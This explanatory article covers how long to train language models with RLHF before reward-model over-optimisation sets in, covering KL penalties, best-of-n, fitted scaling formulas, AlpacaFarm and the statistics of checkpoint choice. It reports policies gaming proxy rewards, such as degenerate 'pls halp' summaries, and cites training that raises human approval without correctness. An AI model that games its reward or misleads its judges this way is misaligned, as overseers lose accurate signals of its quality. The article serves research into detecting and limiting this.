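# Choosing training length to limit reward-model over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

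## Why a training run against a reward model has a best length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down what makes an answer good but most people can tell which of two answers is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats RLHF as now one part of a larger process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

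In an ordinary training run, a reward model trained on human judgements scores the answers, rather than a person, because asking people to grade every answer would cost too much. For a while, the answers improve as the score rises. Then, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), performance by human standards often begins to fall while the score keeps rising. The best time to stop is therefore when performance by human standards peaks, before more training undoes the improvement.

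### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and the *initial policy* is that model before reinforcement learning begins.

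The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. On these pairs the team trained a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between two scores therefore stands for a coin toss, and a gap of one for a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The fit is decent but far from perfect. When Ouyang and colleagues left out one group of contractors at a time, their reward models predicted the absent group's choices 69.6% of the time; the contractors agreed with one another 72.6%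 of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, here with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to raise the probability of tokens (word fragments) in answers that scored above the prediction and lower it for tokens in answers that scored below. To keep each adjustment small, PPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, here 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the answer. The updated policy then answers a new batch. The limit applies to each adjustment separately, so the policy can still change a great deal over hundreds of batches.

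### Why the score and the quality part

The reward model's score is only a *proxy* for the *gold standard*, which a study may measure with human judges or a stronger model in their place.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) listed as weaknesses its reward model's limited capacity and the small amount of comparison data, which came from a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries". InstructGPT had a similar limitation, since most of its comparisons came from the supervised policies. A reward model trained on such data has learned to grade answers like the initial policy's. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers, so each batch tends to be a little less like the reward model's training data. On such unfamiliar answers, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains, the reward model may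 give high scores to poor answers, and the policy shifts towards whatever scores highly.

Answer length is the standard example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where the extra length helps. Stiennon and colleagues found this kind of bias in their reward model. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher in fewer than two-thirds of cases, while human judges preferred it in about 76%.

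Plain noise in the reward model would not be enough to create a best length. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus an independent error, both normally distributed. With the averages set to zero, the expected gold score of an answer is its proxy score multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

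If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy reward is a real gain in quality. Longer training would then always help, though by less than the proxy score suggests. Quality can fall only if the link between the proxy and gold rewards weakens or reverses as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues expect that quality fell in their experiments mainly because the policy's answers moved outside the reward model's training distribution.

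As training continues, the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score rises at first, flattens, reaches its highest point (the *peak*) and then declines. The stage of decline is called *over-optimisation*. Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern using human judges in 2020, and Gao and colleagues later fitted formulas to it. The two curves still appear in textbooks, for example as a schematic in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model, and where a reward model only selects among finished answers.

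Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, but testing on held-out prompts does not expose it if the same reward model does the grading. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert points out in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that an over-optimised policy has become better at earning the reward model's score, on held-out data as well as training data. A team that waits for the held-out score to fall may therefore keep training long after the policy's actual quality has peaked.

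### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Since the trouble comes from distance, researchers need a measure of it. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which they state in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the initial policy, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, which the initial policy gives equally often. After training, the policy gives the long one 90% of the time. The divergence is

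0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the initial policy had given the long answer only 1% of the time and training had raised that to 50%, the divergence would be about 1.6 nats. Making a rare answer common increases the divergence more than making a common answer more common. Real text has too many possible answers to sum over, so the software samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of the divergence, the *distance d*, which is 0.61 in the previous example and 1.27 in this one.

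The same ratio supplies a brake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracts a *KL penalty* from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Stiennon and colleagues say the term deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers near those the reward model saw in training. The coefficient β sets the term's strength. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which is weak enough that a score gap of only 0.09, equivalent to a predicted preference of about 52 to 48, justifies raising the probability of the long answer in the second example from 1% to 50%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports a β of 0.001, but coefficients from different laboratories are only loosely comparable because reward scales differ.

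Lambert calls the penalty the main means of limiting over-optimisation in practice. It is less clear whether the penalty does anything that stopping sooner would not. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so a larger β had much the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

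A reward model can also mislead when the policy isn't being trained. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the winner was "A sponge". At n = 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a far higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single questions are noisy, and at n = 30,000 the winner's gold score was back above that of "A sponge". The gold score rises and then falls cleanly only when averaged over many questions.

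For best-of-n, researchers conventionally take the divergence from a formula that Stiennon and colleagues give:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If u is the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer, picking the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers is the KL divergence from the initial policy, and it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula is exact when no two answers tie and too high when the policy repeats itself. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so best-of-n sampling stays fairly close to the initial policy even when n is very large.

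Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but the PPO policy had moved further. A limit in nats that suits one method therefore will not necessarily suit the other.

### The units of training length

Reports give the length of an RLHF run in several units. An *episode* is one prompt with one answer and one score. A *step* usually means one batch of episodes, but some authors use the word for a single update of the weights, and one batch may be used for several updates. A *pass over the data*, or epoch, uses every prompt once. PPO also has "inner epochs", which are repeated uses of the same batch.

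The first row below gives the summarisation settings of Stiennon and colleagues as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reconstructed them, with a different learning rate. The last row comes from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores answers in groups.

| Run | Total episodes | Episodes per batch | Weight updates per batch | Passes over the prompts | β |
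|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 1,000,000 | 512 | 4 | about 8.6 | 0.05 |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | about 256,000 | 512 | 8 | about 8 | 0.02 |
| Story generation, *Right in the Right Way* | 8 per prompt | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The summarisation run had four times as many episodes as InstructGPT's and about twice as many weight updates (some 7,800 against 4,000), but nearly the same number of passes over the prompts.

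Two runs of the same length can still differ in how much they optimise the policy. A higher learning rate moves the policy further per update, and the rate may change within a run. Anthropic's team, for example, halved it every 100,000 samples in one series of experiments. Model size matters too, since Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters had moved less than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. They also found that divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty, but levels off under a strong penalty. Doubling the steps would therefore roughly quadruple the divergence in a run without a penalty, but hardly change it in a run where it has levelled off.

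This makes KL divergence the more informative unit, at least within one method. The two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared reached their peaks at almost the same divergence. However, KL divergence also rises when a policy drifts in ways unrelated to the reward, so it is an imperfect measure of optimisation.

### The stopping problem

Developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the policy taken at intervals, so they can choose among them later. *Early stopping* means ending the run while the proxy score is still rising, or going back to a checkpoint from that period. If scoring checkpoints against the gold standard cost nothing, a team would score them all and keep the best one.

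Finding the peak with human judges is expensive because it takes many comparisons. A preference rate from 400 comparisons has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so measuring twenty checkpoints at that precision would take 8,000 comparisons. The curve is nearly flat close to the peak, and neighbouring checkpoints may well differ by less than the margin. For this reason, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Training far past the peak also wastes computing time. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their larger summarisation model with reinforcement learning.

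A team can therefore pay people to judge a handful of checkpoints, but the peak may fall between them. It can instead track a cheaper substitute, such as a second reward model or a set of test tasks, which may miss the same errors as the proxy. Or it can try to predict the peak before the run starts, from what it knows about the reward model and its data, though the prediction may not hold under new conditions.

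Stopping too late is harder to notice from the proxy score than stopping too early. A policy stopped before the peak has lost some quality, but its lower proxy score is a sign that more training might have helped. A policy trained past the peak has a higher proxy score, so a team that watches only that score can mistake over-optimisation for progress. Automatic rules can also raise false alarms, so *EvalStop* (2026) treats stopping as a detection problem and counts how often a rule halts a healthy run.

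A team can also try to move the peak by collecting comparisons on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeating this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, and the team still has to decide when to stop training in each round.

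## Human judges find the peak: summarisation in 2020 and AlpacaFarm in 2023

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Human judges rated only the style. The reward did not measure whether the text was coherent or on topic, so the team relied on the KL penalty to keep it so.

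To study the penalty by itself, the team replaced the judges with a classifier that scores how positive a passage is. Maximising that score without a penalty would make the text incoherent. With the penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The initial policy's probability for each continuation changes by a factor that depends on its score. A one-point higher score raises a continuation's odds against another about 2.7-fold at β = 1 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1. So β determines the policy that a long enough run would reach, and the number of steps determines how close the run gets to it. After two million continuations, the team's policies still earned clearly less reward than the best possible policy at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. Policies that moved further from the initial policy earned more reward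 but wrote less natural text.

A fixed β was an unreliable way to set the distance, because runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and let the software adjust the penalty after each batch:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the relative overshoot, (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the policy is at 12 nats and the target is 10, the penalty rises by 2%. The team used targets of 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. A controller like this keeps the policy near a chosen distance, but choosing that distance well requires comparing policies at several distances.

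### A sweep of penalties on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues made that comparison in 2020. Their policies summarised Reddit posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships, in fewer than 48 tokens. Their gold standard was how often paid labellers preferred the policy's summary to one written by the post's author, so 50% means parity.

The team trained policies with PPO against one reward model, using different values of β, and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with worse summaries. The team plotted this curve but did not state the divergence at its peak or at the point where the correlation turned negative.

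The team trained three policies against the same reward model. With β at 0.10 the policy ended 3.8 nats from the initial policy, with 0.07 it ended at 9.4, and with 0.05 at 19.0. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 thus multiplied the divergence by five. The theoretical increase is similar. If the scores of the initial policy's answers follow a normal distribution with variance s², the best policy has a divergence of s²/(2β²), which quadruples when β halves. A team that lowers β in equal steps will therefore get policies with larger and larger gaps in divergence between them, and may miss the peak.

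The policy at the far end of the range was at 250 nats. When a Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its other summaries repeat the same misspelt phrases about people who "stubbornly" do something, and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

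The pleas probably arose because the reward model favoured summaries that ended with a request for help. In a separate test, the team took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts came from people with a problem to solve, so a closing request for help was usually a good sign. The larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

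The reward model in the sweep had also been trained on very little that resembled a heavily optimised summary. It was an earlier version than the one used for the team's main results, and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of these included a summary from a PPO policy, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats. The most strongly optimised summaries in the data came from best-of-63 sampling, at 3.2 nats. The policies at 9.4 and 19 nats were already well outside this range.

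The team then collected about 17,500 more comparisons, roughly 12,000 of which included summaries from the three policies listed above, and trained a new reward model on all the data. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against this reward model won 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries at 18 nats, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The new reward model was therefore still useful at a distance close to that of the furthest earlier policy. A peak measured with one reward model needs to be checked again before it is applied to the next.

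Each point on the curve is the end of a separate run with a different penalty, whereas a developer choosing a checkpoint compares different numbers of steps within one run. The curve can therefore guide when to stop only if quality depends on the divergence alone, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Over-optimisation also occurred with ROUGE, a much older automatic measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with ROUGE as the score, for n up to 2,048, and asked labellers to judge the highest-scoring summaries. Quality peaked sooner than with reward models, and at a much lower level. By the usual formula, best-of-2,048 is only 6.6 nats from the initial policy, so over-optimisation of a crude proxy can occur close to that policy.

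The team also measured how often each proxy agreed with a labeller about two summaries from the same policy. Agreement was lower for a policy that had been through reinforcement learning:

| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised policy | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7B supervised policy | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
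| 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% |

ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to about chance. The reward models' agreement with labellers fell by 7 to 10 points between the second row and the third, but labellers also agreed less with one another, although the figure for their agreement has a standard error of nearly six points. Part of the drop may be because the trained policy's summaries were closer in quality and harder to tell apart. Lower agreement with labellers is therefore a poor stopping signal unless a team also checks how well labellers agree with one another on the same pairs.

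### AlpacaFarm: people, noisy simulators and one consistent judge

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a similar rise and fall on general instructions, such as requests for advice or explanations. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model, on 10,000 example answers. For another 10,000 instructions, crowdworkers compared pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers, at a total cost of about $3,000. The team measured quality by win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which judges preferred the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

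The PPO runs lasted 390 steps, or ten passes over 20,000 instructions. Performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps, which is one to two passes, so at least 310 steps came after the peak. The best policy from human feedback won 55% of comparisons, up from 44% for the initial policy. For best-of-n, the best n was about 16. Human judges gave best-of-16 a win rate of 51% and best-of-1,024, which draws 64 times as many answers, a win rate of 50.7%. This difference is far smaller than the measurement error.

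Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether cheaper, simulated judges would show the same decline. They wrote prompts that made three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003) compare answers, and combined 13 of these simulated judges into a pool. When the pool produced training data, they also flipped a quarter of its choices at random. As an alternative, they used a single GPT-4 prompt, which gives consistent choices. They measured each source's variability by how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others.

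| Source of the comparisons | Variability | Did the win rate decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of choices flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No (best-of-n only) |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, 25% of choices flipped | not given | Apparently, but less strongly (best-of-n only) |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

The noisy pool reproduced the decline but the single consistent judge did not, mostly because of the flipped choices. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which quality declined. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but a developer who relied on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

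The earlier point that noise in a reward model cannot create a best training length applies to independent, normally distributed error in each answer's score. Noise in the *labels* can create one, because the reward model learns from a limited number of them. If the long answer happens to win several mislabelled comparisons, the reward model may learn to score long answers too high in general, and the policy can exploit that mistake on every prompt. Flipping a quarter of the choices also halves the better answer's lead, so an answer that would have won 90% to 10% now wins 70% to 30%. Measuring a lead half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many comparisons, so 10,000 noisy comparisons are roughly as informative as 2,500 clean ones.

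Dubois and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and say that variability accounts for only part of the decline with human feedback. Their results also don't show that a reward model trained on consistent labels is safe to optimise against however far the policy moves from its starting point. Quality may still decline beyond the range they tested. In the main comparison, the same GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the evaluation would not have revealed any flaws in its judgements.

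A simulator can reproduce the decline and still be a poor source of training data. When people judged the policies, the one trained on the noisy pool's choices won 43% of comparisons, slightly below the initial policy's 44%, while the one trained on choices from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. AlpacaFarm also used different penalties, with a β of 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback, because the two reward models had different scales. A developer could use the noisy simulator to learn that a run of ten passes is probably far too long, but would still need people to choose the checkpoint.

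### How many judgements it takes to find a peak

Suppose that judges compare two checkpoints with the same reference model, each on n separate prompts, and that both win about half the time. Each win rate has a variance of 0.25/n, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.5/n). For a gap of 2 percentage points to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, and so

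n = 0.5 / 0.01² = 5,000 comparisons for each checkpoint.

Even this is optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly 2 points, the measured gap will fall below 2 points by chance half the time, and the test will miss it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 10,000 comparisons per checkpoint.

Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people judge one model on 805 instructions, about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, 5,000 comparisons for each of two checkpoints would cost about $3,000, as much as all the human training data in their study.

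Two other designs need fewer judgements. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty affect both win rates in the same direction, so some of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the requirement halves to 2,500 prompts. Judges can also compare the checkpoints directly. If one wins 52% against the reference and the other 50%, the first should win roughly 52% of direct comparisons. A total of 2,500 comparisons would put that result two standard errors from a tie. But ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, so direct comparison is most useful for a final choice between two or three.

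Choosing among many checkpoints introduces a second error. Take ten checkpoints that are all equally good, and judge each on 805 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is

√(0.25 / 805) ≈ 1.76 percentage points,

which is close to the errors that Dubois and colleagues report. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest checkpoint will therefore look about

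1.54 × 1.76 ≈ 2.7 points

better than it is. This is a quarter of the 11 points that human feedback gained in the AlpacaFarm experiment. Using the same prompts for all ten makes the error smaller (about 1.9 points at a correlation of 0.5) but doesn't remove it.

The lucky checkpoint will also score about 3 points above the average of the other nine. If it falls in the middle of the run, the results will appear to rise, peak and decline even though quality never changed. So a drop of a few points after the best checkpoint is weak evidence of over-optimisation when each checkpoint's score is based on a few hundred judgements.

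A team can correct for the inflated score by collecting new judgements of the chosen checkpoint on prompts that played no part in the choice, because the selection does not bias these judgements. It can also judge a much later checkpoint on the same new prompts to test whether the decline is real. At AlpacaFarm's prices, judging both checkpoints on 805 prompts would cost under $500.

A team can choose a checkpoint more reliably by averaging each win rate with those of the checkpoints on either side, which are usually similar in quality. If the errors are independent, this reduces the standard error from 1.76 points to about 1.0, and the three-checkpoint average with the largest upward error overstates quality by less than 1.5 points. But averaging also blurs the peak, and where quality rises quickly and falls slowly, the highest average tends to lie a little after the true peak because a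 window centred slightly later leaves out the steep early part.

If human judges still show no clear preference between two checkpoints, the earlier one is usually the better choice. The judges have found no clear benefit from the extra training, which has moved the model's answers further from those used to train the reward model.

### When the judges are wrong

More comparisons reduce random error, but not mistakes that all the judges share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives an early example in its summarisation experiments, where judges preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The policy had mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences straight from the source on Reddit and 98% on news articles. Judges also preferred the source's first three sentences to the human-written summaries,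 by 97% to 3% on Reddit.

Copying makes a summary accurate, and the instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers also suspected that some judges checked for copied text because that was quick. They warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its training data, because high marks then show only that the model has learned to please that group. A curve of such marks could keep rising while the summaries became less useful.

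Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with their labellers. They gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and stopped using those who performed worst. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a test set, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Some bias may have remained, because the policies wrote longer summaries than the posts' authors had, and adjusting for length lowered the policies' win rate by about 5 points. A preference for longer summaries is partly reasonable, though, since they can cover more of the post.

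The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm had similar tastes. They chose the longer answer 62% of the time and favoured answers with lists 69% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average answer from 278 characters to 570. Dubois and colleagues did not establish how much of the gain in win rate came from better content and how much from length.

A shared bias makes the measured peak come later than the true one if the bias is still growing with distance from the initial policy. Let q(d) be true quality at distance d, and b(d) the amount by which judges overrate the answers there, so that the judges measure q(d) + b(d). At the true peak q has stopped rising, but if b is still growing, so is the sum. Suppose that quality peaks at d = 4 (16 nats) and falls by (d − 4)²/2 percentage points on either side, while the bias adds 2 points for each unit of distance. The judges' ratings then peak at d =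 6 (36 nats). They rate the answers there 2 points higher than those at the true peak, although the answers are actually 2 points worse.

The same error can affect a commercial release. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, people in OpenAI's A/B tests preferred the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, although expert testers had said it "felt off".

The problem is most serious when answers are hard to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. If approval is still rising when correctness has levelled off or begun to fall, a team that stops at peak approval stops too late. For questions with known answers, a team can plot each checkpoint's correctness beside its approval rate. For other questions, it can give a few judges more time or expert help to rate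 a small sample of checkpoints. Any checkpoint where their ratings differ from the ordinary judges' may be a sign that training has already gone too far.

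## OpenAI's 2022 experiments with a simulated human judge

A team can find the peak of a single run by paying for enough human judgements. Finding out how the peak depends on the reward model, its data and the policy takes many runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with another reward model.

OpenAI used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the simulated human judge, or "gold" model. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The team made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers. The team optimised them with best-of-n and PPO, and used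 no KL penalty except in one experiment.

Afterwards, the team shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.8 therefore means the policy's answers score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations higher than the initial policy's.

Quality rose and then fell even though the gold model's choices were perfectly consistent, so a peak can occur without noisy labels. AlpacaFarm, however, found no decline with a consistent GPT-4 judge. The results may differ because many of the proxies here were far smaller than the gold model and could not reproduce its judgement.

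### Two formulas for the gold score

For best-of-n, the gold score R at distance d from the initial policy follows

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves with distance, and β describes how quickly that improvement diminishes. Each method has its own fitted values. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which earlier sections also called β.

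Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes of curve. They chose the best-of-n formula when their data went only to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement-learning formula has passed a weaker test. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared it with the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

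That formula must also be wrong very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but the team found that the revised formula extrapolated much worse.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β), with height R* = α²/(4β).

A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

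d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height R* = βd*.

Dividing the reinforcement-learning formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, which is a straight line when plotted against log d. Two checkpoints are therefore enough to estimate both coefficients and predict a peak that the run has not yet reached. Suppose that a policy has a gold score of 0.534 at 4 nats and 0.735 at 16 nats (invented numbers). R/d is then 0.267 at d = 2 and 0.184 at d = 4. The drop of 0.083, divided by log 2, gives β = 0.12, and α is 0.267 + 0.083 = 0.35. The predicted peak is at

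d* = exp(0.35/0.12 − 1) ≈ 6.8,

which is about 46 nats, with a gold score of 0.12 × 6.8 ≈ 0.82.

The predicted peak is sensitive to small errors in the score because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. If the score at 16 nats were 0.02 higher, the predicted peak would move from 46 nats to 61, and if it were 0.02 lower, to 36. If the scores have a variance of one, reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 2,500 scored answers. But the curve is so flat near its peak that stopping at 36 or 61 nats instead of 46 would lose only about 1% of the gain.

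### What it costs to stop early or late

The same formula shows how much a larger mistake costs. Suppose that a reinforcement-learning run stops at x times the peak distance. Substituting xd* for d gives

R(xd*) = xd*(α − β log d* − β log x) = βd* · x(1 − log x),

because α − β log d* equals β at the peak. The run therefore keeps a share x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. For best-of-n, the same substitution gives x(2 − x).

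| Distance as a multiple of the peak distance | KL in the example above | Share of the gain kept, reinforcement learning | Share of the gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 nats | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 nats | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 104 nats | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 185 nats | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 341 nats | 0% | worse than the initial policy |

These shares are arithmetic from the fitted formulas, not measurements. The nats in the second column apply only to the reinforcement-learning example.

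In a PPO run without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Since d is the square root of KL, x is also roughly a ratio of steps. If the best length is 1,000 steps, a run of 500 gets about 85% of the gain at the best length, a run of 2,000 gets about 61%, and a run of 2,700 leaves the policy about as good as it was before training. The rule doesn't apply once a penalty has made the KL level off, so it can't be used for the AlpacaFarm runs, which trained with a penalty for five to ten times their best length.

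Training for twice the best length loses more of the gain than training for half of it. Stopping too early still improves on the initial policy, while training for too long can leave the policy worse than it started. A team that is unsure of the best length should therefore lean towards a shorter run. Suppose the best length is equally likely to be 500 or 2,000 steps, with the same peak gain in either case. Stopping halfway between them, at 1,250 steps, would keep 56% of that gain on average. The best average, 82%, comes from stopping at about 660 steps.

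With best-of-n, overshooting the peak far enough to lose much of the gain takes a very large number of answers. Suppose α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, which are again invented values. The peak is then at 5.4 nats, or about 630 answers per prompt. Drawing 60,000 answers would still keep 87% of the peak gain. The gain would fall to zero at twice the peak distance, which would take about 8 billion answers to reach.

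### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow longer runs. For proxies trained on 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant for reinforcement learning, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves the peak to a much higher KL. If a larger reward model lowered β from 0.12 to 0.10 in the earlier example, the peak would move from 46 nats to 148, and its height would rise from 0.82 to 1.22. A KL limit that suits one reward model could therefore forgo much of the improvement available with a larger one.

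More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. The team found no clean formula linking the coefficients to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later tried to find one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

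Gao and colleagues suspected, and found weak evidence, that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If this held precisely, a team could choose a training length from the loss alone. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The small differences in loss did not predict which ones a policy could exploit. The model with the highest loss showed no over-optimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Held-out loss may therefore distinguish good reward models from poor ones but be too imprecise to set a stopping point.

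Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, which suggests that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Its KL rose more slowly per step, so a team that finds the peak on a small policy can probably reuse the KL value for a larger one, but not the number of steps. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, although they saw similar results with a second, larger reward model.

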